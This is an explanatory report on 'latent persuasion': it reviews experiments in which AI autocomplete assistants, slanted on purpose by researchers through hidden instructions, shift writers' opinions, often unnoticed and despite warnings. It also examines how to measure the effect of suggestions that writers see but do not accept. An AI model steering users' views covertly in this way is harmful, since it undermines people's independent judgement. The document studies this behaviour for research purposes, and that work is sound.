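# Measuring opinion shifts caused by AI writing suggestions that people see but do not use

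## What unused suggestions are and what counts as an opinion shift

An AI writing assistant uses a language model, which is software that predicts likely next words from the text so far, to help a person write. Many assistants work as autocomplete. As the person types, the program suggests a continuation, usually in grey, which the person can accept or ignore by typing on. Google's Smart Compose in Gmail and Microsoft's predictive text in Outlook are examples. People mostly keep typing, so in an ordinary writing session they see a good deal of suggested text that they do not use.

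That text may matter because a slanted assistant, one instructed to favour one side of an issue, can shift the opinions of people who write with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found such a shift in views on whether social media is good for society. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same pattern from two further experiments with 2,582 participants. But most people in the 2023 experiment used some of the suggestions they saw, so how much of the shift comes from seeing alone is a separate question that is harder to measure.

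### How inline autocomplete works

Inline autocomplete shows its text directly at the cursor, as a continuation of the writer's sentence. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, call this the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing today. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing about gratitude, describes a typical version. When the writer pauses for about one second, a few faded words appear after the cursor. Pressing Tab adds them to the text. Pressing Esc or continuing to type removes them, and the program may suggest something new at the next pause.

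When the writer pauses, the editor sends the text so far to a language model and displays the reply as a suggestion. Jakesch and colleagues set the pause at 750 milliseconds. With the time for the model's reply, the grey text appeared about a second and a half after the last keystroke, letter by letter, and could run to two sentences or more. Participants accepted it word by word and could also ask for a different suggestion. In a later experiment on essays by Indian and American writers, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) cut the pause to 100 milliseconds and limited suggestions to ten words. A short pause produces many brief suggestions, some of which appear mid-thought and vanish with the next keystroke, while a long pause produces fewer, at moments when the writer has actually stopped.

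Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed the interaction logs of the 2023 experiment and found that people with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on their essay, with a suggestion on the screen for roughly 110 of those seconds. Some of that was ordinary thinking time, since people without an assistant pause too. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have stayed on the screen for 72 seconds during the pauses of people who wrote unaided. They attributed the remaining 37 to 42 seconds, as a minimum, to reading and judging suggestions.

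### How often people accept

A long-available figure for how often people accept suggestions comes from Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*. In that study, 156 people each wrote four short emails, three of them with suggestions, which appeared in a pop-up list of one, three or six phrases. Of the lists shown, 14.8% led to an accepted suggestion that stayed in the final email. The rate was about 10% for lists of one phrase and 19% for lists of six. This is now a historical figure, because the study used GPT-2, which is very weak by present standards. A pop-up list also differs from grey text.

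Writers still seem to leave most suggestions unused when the model is better, judging by the study by Agarwal and colleagues. Their assistant ran on GPT-4o and showed suggestions as grey inline text. The 65 people who wrote with it saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%. The tasks and interfaces differ between studies, so this is not a clean comparison of models. On average, each person saw about 185 suggestions over four short essays and did not use about 162 of them. Of the rejected suggestions, 68.8% disappeared within half a second, which is little time to read up to ten words. The other 50 or so per person stayed on the screen for longer, and the writer still did not use them.

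An acceptance rate depends on how it is averaged, which suggestions count as shown, and whether writers asked for them. Agarwal and colleagues also averaged the rate essay by essay, and got 25% for the Indian writers and 19% for the Americans, compared with 12.3% for the same suggestions pooled together. The pooled figure gives every suggestion equal weight, so a writer who triggers hundreds and accepts a handful lowers it more than if each essay counted once. *AI-Assisted SQL Authoring at Industry Scale* (2024) reports a rate of 21% for an autocomplete tool that Meta's employees use to write database queries, but counts only suggestions that stayed up for more than 750 milliseconds. Writers accept suggestions far more often when they have to ask for them. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) reports rates of 37% to 61% in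 that case, depending on the version of the tool.

The largest counts from everyday use concern programmers, whose editors have shown suggestions as grey inline text for years. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of the completions generated for users of JetBrains editors appear on screen, and that programmers accept 31% of those, or about one in ten of all completions generated. This section counts a suggestion as unused only if someone was shown it, so it excludes the completions that never appeared. Code is also not prose, and programmers choosing a line of Python are not weighing an opinion, so these rates are better evidence of the habit of typing past grey text than of persuasion.

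That habit is very strong, and it leaves almost no trace of what the person thought. In the essay experiment, only 0.6% of rejections involved the Escape key; in all other cases the writer went on typing. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) sorts suggestions into those that programmers accept, explicitly dismiss or ignore, and programmers explicitly dismiss only about 2% of the grey-text suggestions that appear. An ignored suggestion may be one that the writer read twice and disliked, or one that the writer never looked at. Buschek and colleagues make the same point about their pop-up lists. Phone users also often check the list of suggested words and pick nothing, perhaps, as *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) speculates, because they only wanted to check a spelling.

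### Three meanings of "unused"

The word "unused" can describe a suggestion, a person or an idea, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A suggestion is unused if the tool displayed it and the writer did not accept it. Nearly all suggestions are unused by this definition, but almost everyone who leaves some unused also accepts others a few seconds earlier or later. In the email study, writers accepted nothing from about 85% of the lists of suggestions, yet 411 of the 468 emails written with suggestions (87.8%) contained at least one accepted phrase.

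Applied to a person, "unused" means that the writer saw suggestions and accepted none, which makes that writer a non-accepter. About one in four participants with an assistant in the 2023 experiment were non-accepters. They were not a random group, because they chose not to press Tab, and people whose views probably clashed with the assistant's side accepted less.

The strictest meaning concerns content. Here a suggestion goes unused only if neither its words nor its idea enters the text, and a log of keystrokes cannot establish that. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One of them, who took a dim view of social media, kept getting suggestions in praise of it. This person wanted the suggested text gone and something "much more negative" in its place, and said of one point that it was "making me want to argue against this". A log would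 record a rejection. But the writer is now answering a point that the assistant raised, in words that are entirely the writer's own. (In the larger set of logs, too, people typed more of their own words on topics that the assistant had suggested more often.)

The example also shows that a rejected suggestion may push a writer's opinion away from the view it expresses. If some people move towards the assistant's side and others move away from it, the average shift can be near zero even though the suggestions affected many people.

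Some cases are harder to classify. A writer may accept a phrase and then delete all of it, but the suggestion was still used briefly. Buschek and colleagues found that people edited 21.3% of the phrases they accepted. A matching idea does not by itself prove that the suggestion was its source, since plenty of people asked about social media would bring up loneliness without prompting. For measuring opinion, the clearest test of use is whether the writer accepted the suggestion. The exposure effect is the part of an opinion shift that comes from seeing suggestions when the person has accepted no suggested text. It includes cases where the writer gets an idea from reading a suggestion and later expresses it in their own words.

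### Opinion on the page, in a survey and over time

To measure opinion, Jakesch and colleagues split each post into sentences and had 500 independent judges label whether each sentence argued that social media is good for society, bad for society, both, or neither. After the writing, they also asked the participants, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?"

The opinion expressed in a post can differ from the writer's own. Someone who accepts three cheerful sentences about social media has written a more cheerful post, whatever they privately think, and may have accepted them only to finish a paid task sooner. When suggestions go unused, the post contains no suggested words, so it can shift only through what the writer chose to type. But people also write things they do not quite believe, for the sake of an argument or an audience, so the survey answer is the better guide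 to what they think.

Participants' answers may not reflect their opinions, because they may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly (a demand effect). To reduce this effect, Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking their main question immediately after the writing task.

An answer given a few minutes after writing is not the same as a lasting attitude. A person who has just spent five minutes writing about the harms of social media has those harms in mind and may answer differently next week. Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether the shift persisted and thought it was "likely transient". This report therefore distinguishes attitude shift from opinion drift. An attitude shift is the difference in reported opinion, measured once, that researchers attribute to the suggestions in an experiment. Opinion drift is movement that lasts or builds up over time, and it is the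 subject of much of the worry about everyday writing tools.

### Reading the numbers

Experiments on this subject randomly assign participants to different versions of the tool. Jakesch and colleagues randomly divided their 1,506 participants into three groups: one had an assistant that favoured social media, one had an assistant that criticised it, and one had no assistant. The group without an assistant is the control group, which shows what participants would write and answer anyway. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the assistant. The experiment randomised who saw suggestions, but not who accepted them.

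Surveys usually record opinions on a five-point scale, for instance from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and researchers then compare the average answers of the groups. A gap of 0.3 points might be large or small depending on how widely people's answers vary. The effect size d takes care of this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of the answers:

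d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In the 2023 experiment, each assistant group's posts differed from the control group's by about 0.29 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good for society). The standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5. Jakesch and colleagues call that large, though by the usual rule of thumb 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 a small one. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, an effect of d = 0.2 is a difference of 0.24 points, the same as if roughly one person in four moved a single step and nobody else moved.

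The difference of 0.29 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.33. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no shift, but they don't show that there was none. With few participants, the interval can be so wide that it includes both zero and a shift large enough to matter.

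### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues named the phenomenon latent persuasion. It occurs when a language model influences the opinions of people who write with it by producing some views more often than others, so that they see those views more often and find them easier to express.

In the ordinary kind of persuasion, someone wants an audience to believe something, composes a message to that end and delivers it. The audience can usually tell that a message has arrived, and often who sent it. With latent persuasion there may be no message and no persuader. The lean can be an accident of how a company built its model, unknown even to the company, and it can differ between users, products and contexts. What reaches the writer is a series of fragments, each of which looks like help with the current sentence. Jakesch and colleagues compare this to a default option on a form, which changes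 what people do by making one choice more convenient than the rest. (Their own assistants leaned on purpose, because they wanted to find out what a strong lean could do.)

The comparison with defaults fits accepted suggestions best. A default works when people go along with it, and one explanation Jakesch and colleagues consider is that people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so they come to agree with a sentence after accepting it. People who accept no suggestions have no such behaviour to infer from. If unused suggestions shift opinion, they must do it some other way, for example by introducing an argument the writer had not thought of, or by keeping the writer's attention on one side of the question long enough to affect the answer that follows.

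## The two main experiments on biased autocomplete

Most of the evidence that autocomplete shifts opinions comes from the 2023 paper by Jakesch and colleagues and from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, led the second paper and its two experiments. Four people (Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman) co-wrote both papers, so the second is a follow-up by largely the same team rather than an independent check.

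In all three experiments, people wrote a short text about a public issue, some of them with a slanted assistant, and then answered a question about that issue. The experiments differ mainly in whether the researchers compared the assistant with one leaning the other way, a plain list of arguments, or the writer's own opinion some weeks earlier.

### Social media: two assistants with opposite slants

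Jakesch and colleagues built an imitation of a Reddit discussion page with the question "Is social media good for society?" and asked participants to reply in at least five sentences. They wanted a topic that anyone could write about and that few people had entrenched views on. There were 507 people in the control group, 508 in the group whose assistant favoured social media and 491 in the group whose assistant criticised it. All were adults in the United States, and six in ten leaned liberal. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and the researchers slanted its suggestions by including a hidden instruction in the text sent to the model.

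The assistants changed the text of the posts, with an effect of d = 0.5. People in the control group were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Compared with the control group, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

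Some of that effect is probably due to convenience, since paid participants can finish sooner by pressing Tab. Among people who spent less than 160 seconds on their post, the gap from the control group was 0.38 on the scale from −1 to +1. Among those who took four to six minutes, it was 0.20, or d = 0.34. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that haste contributed to the effect but does not explain all of it. That seems right, though the comparison is confounded because accepting text also makes people faster, so the quick group contains many heavy users of the assistant, whatever their reasons for using it.

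Few participants let the assistant write their whole post. Those with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, accepted 11.5% whole, and wrote the rest jointly, typically by typing a few words and letting the assistant finish. One in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the assistant, and about one in four used none of its text.

The finding that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant agreed with them is plausible, but it rests on an imperfect measure. The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought of social media before the discussion, and by then the assistant had slightly influenced their answers.

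The shift was smaller in the later survey than in the posts. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, 33% said that it is not, and the rest were undecided. Among people who used the favourable assistant, 45% said that it is good. On a numerical scale, this assistant moved answers by d = 0.22 and the critical one by d = 0.19 in the other direction, so their users ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. With about 500 people per group, each d value has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the true effects could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.3.

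The best feature of this design is that the two assistants had opposite slants. The two groups' answers moved apart, so the content of the suggestions must have mattered. If any clever writing tool put people in a better mood about technology, and that made them think more kindly of social media, both assistants would have pushed answers upwards.

The effects on the posts and on the survey are averages over everyone who had an assistant, including the quarter who accepted no suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues report no separate survey result for that quarter, so the 2023 experiment does not show whether seeing suggestions was enough to shift opinions.

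### Standardized testing: autocomplete against a list

The first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues came closer to this question. Dolan (2026) describes it in the most detail, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The researchers asked 1,485 people to write a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another had a GPT-3.5 autocomplete assistant biased in favour of standardized testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which participants could accept with the Tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that placed the question about testing among unrelated ones to make the purpose harder to guess.

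People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

This shift of 0.45 points looks larger than the one in 2023, but comparing them requires a standard deviation, which neither article gives. A standard deviation between 1.0 and 1.4 would be ordinary on a five-point scale, and would put d between 0.32 and 0.45, roughly one and a half to two times the 2023 effect. The topic, the model and the length of the suggestions all differed, so it would be hard to explain the larger effect. All the suggestions in this experiment favoured testing, so it lacks the check that opposite slants provided in 2023.

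The list group makes this experiment valuable because it helps separate the effect of the assistant's arguments from the effect of receiving them in the middle of composing a sentence. If the arguments alone caused the shift in opinion, people who read them as a list should have shifted about as much as people who wrote with the assistant. They shifted less, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues think that writing with the assistant adds something that reading does not.

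It is less clear why the list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, because the two differ in several ways. People read the list once, before they started writing, whereas suggestions kept appearing throughout the essay. Each suggestion also continued the writer's own sentence, and its grey text at the cursor was harder to ignore than a list, which people can skim. Finally, people could press Tab to accept a suggestion but not an item on the list. Acceptance matters a great deal if the missing Tab key explains the weaker effect, but less if timing and attention explain it.

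Dolan also reports only that the list had a weaker effect, not how much weaker. The size matters because a list that produced four-fifths of the shift would suggest that the arguments were the main cause, while one that produced almost none would suggest that the writing was.

### The people who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words. News coverage has emphasized these participants, and the claim about them has been worded in ways that differ in meaning.

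Dolan writes that the shift occurred "even among" these participants, which literally means that people who accepted nothing shifted when considered on their own. But Williams-Ceci says in the same article that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Science News likewise reports that the exposed group moved almost half a point, "including those who did not accept any" suggestions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also uses "including". That word fits the weaker claim that the researchers found a shift in the average for everyone with an assistant, without first excluding the people who accepted nothing.

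The weaker claim can be true when the stronger one is false. Suppose the average shift was 0.45 points and 30% of the group didn't move at all. The other 70% would need to have moved by an average of 0.64 points (0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45), which is possible on a five-point scale. The average would also be 0.45 if everyone moved by that amount, or if the non-accepters moved away from the assistant's position and the others moved far enough towards it.

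Williams-Ceci goes on to say that mere exposure "may be enough even if people resist using" the suggestions. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and the "may" is important. None of the three articles gives a separate figure for people who accepted nothing, a confidence interval for them, or a comparison between them and the people who accepted some text. So the coverage supports a shift among people who *had* a slanted assistant, and gives no number for the exposure effect. (A separate figure would still need care, because people chose for themselves whether to accept.)

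### Four topics, an earlier baseline and two warnings

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 1,097 participants and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. Each participant wrote about one topic, chosen at random. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued with a claim that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

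The researchers had measured everyone's opinion weeks before the writing session, so they could track how each person's opinion changed, whereas the earlier experiments had only compared groups at the end. People with an assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's side. People in the control group did not move, which suggests that writing an essay on the death penalty did not by itself cause the shift.

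The additional topics also help. Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media partly because opinions on it are soft, and had left open whether their finding would hold where people are more committed. Many Americans have heard the arguments about the death penalty many times. Scientific American reports that the shift appeared across all the topics, but none of the articles gives its size for each one, so a reader can't tell whether opinions shifted less on the death penalty than on genetically modified food. The articles also don't give an average for the second experiment alone. Dolan attributes the figure of nearly half a point to the first experiment, and Science News doesn't say which experiment it comes from.

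This experiment also tested whether telling participants that the assistant was biased would reduce the shift. The researchers told some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. They expected this to help, since similar warnings have protected people against misinformation, but it did not reduce the shift in either group.

How much this null result shows depends on how small a reduction the experiment could detect, and the articles give no group sizes. If the 1,097 people were split equally into four groups (control, no warning, warning before, debriefing after), each group had about 275 members. A simple comparison of final answers between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations. If the shift was about 0.35 standard deviations, a warning that removed a third of it could easily have gone undetected. Using the earlier baseline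 would have narrowed the margin, by an amount that depends on how stable people's answers were over those weeks. Williams-Ceci told Dolan both that the warnings didn't make "any dent" in the shift and that they didn't "reliably reduce" it, and the second phrase is safer because the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

Warnings also failed in a related experiment. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 669 people write paragraphs of political opinion and then let them edit an AI's version. Some had to click through a notice that AI tends to make the writer's opinion seem more extreme, or that it changes the text in other ways. Without a notice, people edited the AI's text 23% of the time. The notices had no reliable effect on that rate or on how often people preferred the AI's text to their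 own. The study measured what people were willing to put their name to, not what they believed afterwards, so it doesn't show whether warnings prevent opinion shifts. Still, both results suggest that a general warning is little help to people looking at a particular sentence that seems fine. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear alongside the biased suggestion to work.

### How many people noticed

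In the 2023 experiment, most people did not notice that their assistant's suggestions favored one side. Among people whose view matched the suggestions, only 10% disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among people whose view the suggestions opposed, 30% disagreed, but more than half agreed, and only 15% said that the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise. According to Science News, about three-quarters of people with an assistant in the 2026 experiments found its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

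These percentages may overstate how many people failed to notice the bias. "Balanced and reasonable" combines two judgments, so a person who noticed that all the suggestions favored the same side might well have agreed with the statement because the suggestions seemed reasonable.

People were also reluctant to say that the assistant had affected them. When Jakesch and colleagues asked whether it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, 34% of those who shared its view said yes, compared with about 20% of those who did not share it. The second group also accepted fewer suggestions. The assistant may have influenced them less, but people may also judge its influence by how much of its text they used, which would make the influence of unused suggestions particularly hard to notice. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed, for example, denied any influence because "in the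 end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

Researchers therefore have to compare randomly assigned groups to find an exposure effect, because they can't find one by asking people whether they were exposed to anything persuasive.

### Replications and related experiments

Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that Jakesch's team repeated the social media experiment with a different topic and that the assistant swayed participants again. This may well be an early account of the standardized-testing experiment, so counting it as additional evidence would be unwise.

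A different group, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), measured people's judgements after they wrote with slanted autocomplete. For *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, they recruited 672 people to evaluate Jennifer and John, two applicants for a financial analyst job with equally good résumés. Participants read both résumés and then, no longer able to see them, wrote about 150 words on each applicant with an assistant running on GPT-4o. The suggestions for John were always neutral. Participants were randomly assigned to receive suggestions for Jennifer that were neutral, stereotypically feminine ("warm and friendly") or stereotypically masculine ("courageous and decisive").

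The masculine suggestions led people to rate Jennifer as more competent and made them more likely to trust her to lead a difficult project, but fewer people wanted to work with her. Participants in the other two groups offered John a higher salary than Jennifer, and this gap disappeared with the masculine suggestions. When participants had to choose one person to hire, all three groups chose John more often, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

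This experiment is especially relevant because participants had to see suggestions but did not have to use them. Pressing Tab displayed a suggestion, and participants had to press it at least eight times, but they never had to accept one. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that decisions were more strongly affected among people who saw more suggestions or among those who accepted more.

If the opinion shift came mostly from accepting suggestions, people who accepted more of them would probably have shifted more. The lack of a clear trend like this is weak evidence that exposure matters by itself. With 672 people, the result doesn't rule out a modest trend, and everyone saw at least eight suggestions, so there was no group with very low exposure to compare with.

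Two other features of the design make it hard to apply the result to political opinions. Participants rated the candidates with their own written evaluations displayed at the top of the page, so rereading the text could have influenced their ratings. They also knew Jennifer only from a résumé they could no longer see, so they might have taken a suggestion that she is decisive as a fact about her and used it to fill a gap in memory. People don't depend on an autocomplete tool in this way for their views on the death penalty.

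Other recent work measures only the text people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing, describes earlier findings as mixed on whether an assistant's bias carries over into people's text. It mentions a 2023 experiment on German-language peer review that found no carry-over, probably because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias. An experiment whose suggestions have little or no bias can't show that people resist strongly biased suggestions.

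### Why opinions might shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments were not designed to identify a psychological mechanism. The two papers and the interviews include several possible mechanisms, only some of which require a person to accept a suggestion.

**New information** is the simplest explanation. A writer reads a suggestion containing an argument they hadn't considered, finds it convincing, and changes their opinion. They only have to read the suggestion for this to happen. The list in the standardized-testing experiment tested this explanation, and it had a weaker effect than autocomplete, so new information is unlikely to account for the whole effect. Jakesch and colleagues add that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence onwards, whereas gradual persuasion should have made the lean grow. This second point is not very strong, because one good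 argument can work immediately and people don't always write what they have come to think.

Jakesch and colleagues also consider **normative influence**, in which people adjust their views to meet the expectations of others. Writers might treat the assistant as a knowledgeable companion and drift towards its opinion out of something like politeness or deference, even if they accept none of its suggestions. But participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. A warning that the assistant is biased should also weaken deference, but the 2026 experiment detected no such weakening.

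In the **cognitive dissonance** explanation, people feel uncomfortable after writing something that conflicts with their opinion, and they reduce the discomfort by changing the opinion. **Self-perception** means that people infer their opinions from what they have just written, which can happen without discomfort. Both explanations work very well for suggestions that people accept.

Both could still work for people who accept no suggestions, because they require a slanted essay, and a person can write one without pressing Tab. If the suggestions keep bringing up the harms of social media, a writer may start describing those harms in their own words and then infer an opinion from what they wrote. Williams-Ceci is confident that the shift had something to do with people writing in a more biased way. For this to explain a shift among people who accepted no suggestions, their essays would have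 to lean towards the assistant's side too. Researchers could easily check this with the texts and logs such experiments produce, but the articles on the 2026 experiments don't mention a result.

In the logs from 2023, Bhat and colleagues found that people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing something about it themselves, not counting accepted text. This hints that suggestions can influence people who don't use them, but the figure includes people who accepted some suggestions and then elaborated on them. The influence may also partly run the other way, because autocomplete continues whatever the writer is already discussing. Someone who begins a paragraph on addiction will see suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal.

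The last candidate is **biased scanning**. While writing, people search their memory for things to say, and the suggestions keep the search on one side of the issue. When the survey question arrives, arguments for that side come to mind more easily and tip the answer. One of the interviewed writers described something close to this after seeing critical suggestions: "I started thinking less about the pros." (This writer did accept suggestions, so the remark illustrates the process without showing that it happens in people who accept none.)

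Biased scanning requires only that people pay attention to the suggestions, not that they accept them or write a slanted essay. It also fits the other results fairly well. A list that people read before writing would affect their thoughts less by the time of the survey than suggestions that kept appearing until the last sentence. And a warning that the assistant is biased doesn't bring the missing arguments to mind. Someone who has spent five minutes thinking about why tests are fair still remembers those reasons, and would have to make an effort to think of the opposing ones.

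## Separating the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of using them

If suggestions can shift opinions just by keeping a writer focused on one side of an issue, people who never accept one should shift too. The obvious check is to compare the survey answers of participants who accepted no suggestions with those of the control group. Neither group's essays contain accepted text, so the groups seem to differ only in whether they saw suggestions.

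But the control group and the non-accepters also differ in who belongs to them. The control group is a cross-section of the whole sample, so it includes many people who would have accepted suggestions if they had seen any. The non-accepter group excludes everyone who liked a suggestion enough to use it.

### Why non-accepters and controls are different people

Participants accept suggestions after random assignment, and in the 2023 experiment acceptance was more common among people who agreed with the assistant. Statisticians call it post-treatment conditioning when an analysis selects participants by something that happened after assignment and that the assignment could affect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found this practice in 35 of the 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals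 published from 2012 to 2014. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be any size, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

An experiment by Montgomery and colleagues shows how misleading it can be to group participants by something measured after the treatment. About 1,200 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to Eid politically, which they were asked about after reading the biography. Among those who felt close, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. But the endorsement had made Eid look more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. Those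 people averaged slightly left of centre in the control group and right of centre in the endorsement group.

The mismatch can be worse in an autocomplete experiment. Everyone in the Eid study could answer the question about closeness, but people in a control group without suggestions cannot accept one, so the researcher compares a selected group with an unselected one.

### The exposure effect as a causal quantity

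A little notation makes the problem exact. Each participant has two possible survey answers: Y(1), the answer they would give after writing with suggestions, and Y(0), the answer they would give after writing without them. The experiment reveals only one of the two. Let A(1) be the number of suggestions that a person would accept if shown some. Everyone has a value of A(1), including people in the control group, though in their case nobody gets to see it. The exposure effect among non-accepters is then

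E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A(1) = 0]

where E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". These people accept nothing, so no part of this effect can come from accepted text.

The tempting comparison subtracts the control group's average from the non-accepters' average, which gives E[Y(1) | A(1) = 0] − E[Y(0)]. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | A(1) = 0] splits this difference into two parts:

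E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A(1) = 0] + (E[Y(0) | A(1) = 0] − E[Y(0)])

The part before the brackets is the exposure effect, and the part in brackets is the selection bias. The selection bias is the difference in average opinion that would exist between people who would not accept suggestions if shown them and the whole sample if nobody had seen any suggestions.

Suppose that the suggestions have no effect on anyone. Half of the sample agrees with the assistant and half disagrees, and people who disagree are more likely to accept nothing:

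| | Average answer (1 to 5) | Share who accept nothing | Non-accepters, as a share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the assistant | 4 | 10% | 5% |
| Disagree with the assistant | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The non-accepters' average is (0.05 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.30 = 2.33, compared with 3.0 in the control group. So they appear to have moved 0.67 points away from the assistant's position, even though nobody's opinion changed. If the suggestions had really shifted the non-accepters 0.4 points towards the assistant, their average would still be only 2.73, and the comparison would still show a shift in the wrong direction. A real shift of 0.67 points towards the assistant would bring their average to 3.0, the same as the control group's, so the comparison would show no effect.

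In this example, the people who accepted a suggestion average 3.29, which is 0.29 above the control group. A researcher who looked at both groups would find a false pattern, in which suggestions seem to persuade the people who use them and put off the people who don't.

Using two assistants with opposite slants makes this problem worse. With an assistant that argues the other side, the non-accepters would mostly be people from the other half of the sample, and their average would be 3.67. The two groups of non-accepters would then differ by 1.33 points even if the suggestions changed nobody's opinion. Opposite slants are useful for comparing everyone who had one assistant with everyone who had the other, but not for comparing only the people who accepted nothing.

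The bias can also make non-accepters' views look closer to the assistant's. People with firm views may have their arguments ready and find the suggestions a nuisance, while undecided people rely on them. If the assistant favours standardized tests, fluent writers may have little use for autocomplete and may also have done well on such tests and like them. If 50% of those who agreed with the assistant accepted nothing, and only 10% of those who disagreed, the non-accepters would average 3.67 and would appear to have shifted by two-thirds of a point even though their opinions had not changed.

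Researchers often check whether people who accepted more suggestions shifted more, as in the hiring experiment by Liu and colleagues. This analysis has the same weakness, because people choose how much to accept. That choice may depend on their prior opinions, which could create a trend or hide a real effect of accepting suggestions.

The standard remedy for participants who don't take up a treatment doesn't help here either. Montgomery and colleagues describe how researchers can use random assignment as an "instrument" to estimate the effect on those who do take it up. In the simplest case, they divide the average shift by the share of people who accepted at least one suggestion. But this is valid only if suggestions have no effect on people who accept none, and whether they do is what the researcher wants to find out.

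### What a baseline repairs

If researchers measure opinion before the writing task, they can compare non-accepters with controls who started from the same position. In the example, one in six non-accepters agreed with the assistant at the start and five in six disagreed. Weighting the control group in those proportions lowers its average to 2.33, the same as the non-accepters' average, so the false effect disappears.

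This works in general only if the baseline captures everything that affects both acceptance and the final answer. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state that comparing people by an intermediate behaviour has a valid causal meaning only if that behaviour is "essentially randomized" once treatment and the measured characteristics are taken into account. Here, pressing Tab would have to be effectively random among people who gave the same baseline answer. But two people who both answered 2 may differ in how sure they are, how much they know about the topic and how easily they write, and any of these could affect both whether they press Tab and their final answer.

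Baseline answers are also noisy. Suppose the baseline question puts one person in five on the wrong side of the issue, while acceptance depends on what people really think. The reweighted control group then averages 2.76 instead of 2.33, which leaves a false effect of −0.43. In this example, reweighting on a baseline that is right 80% of the time removes only a little over a third of the bias.

Subtracting each person's baseline answer from their final answer is less sensitive to random errors, because they tend to average out. This approach assumes instead that, without suggestions, the non-accepters would have changed by the same amount as the control group. In the 2026 experiment with an earlier baseline, the control group did not move on average. But writing could have made opponents more opposed and supporters more supportive, and these shifts could have cancelled out. If so, and if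 most non-accepters are opponents, the control group's average change is a poor estimate of how they would have changed without suggestions.

The baseline must also be measured before the writing. Jakesch and colleagues relied on recalled opinions because they worried that people who stated an opinion beforehand would stick to it. But the assistant shifted those recollections by 14% of their standard deviation, so adjusting for them would also be post-treatment conditioning. Asking people beforehand, though, may change how they react to the suggestions. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off formally.

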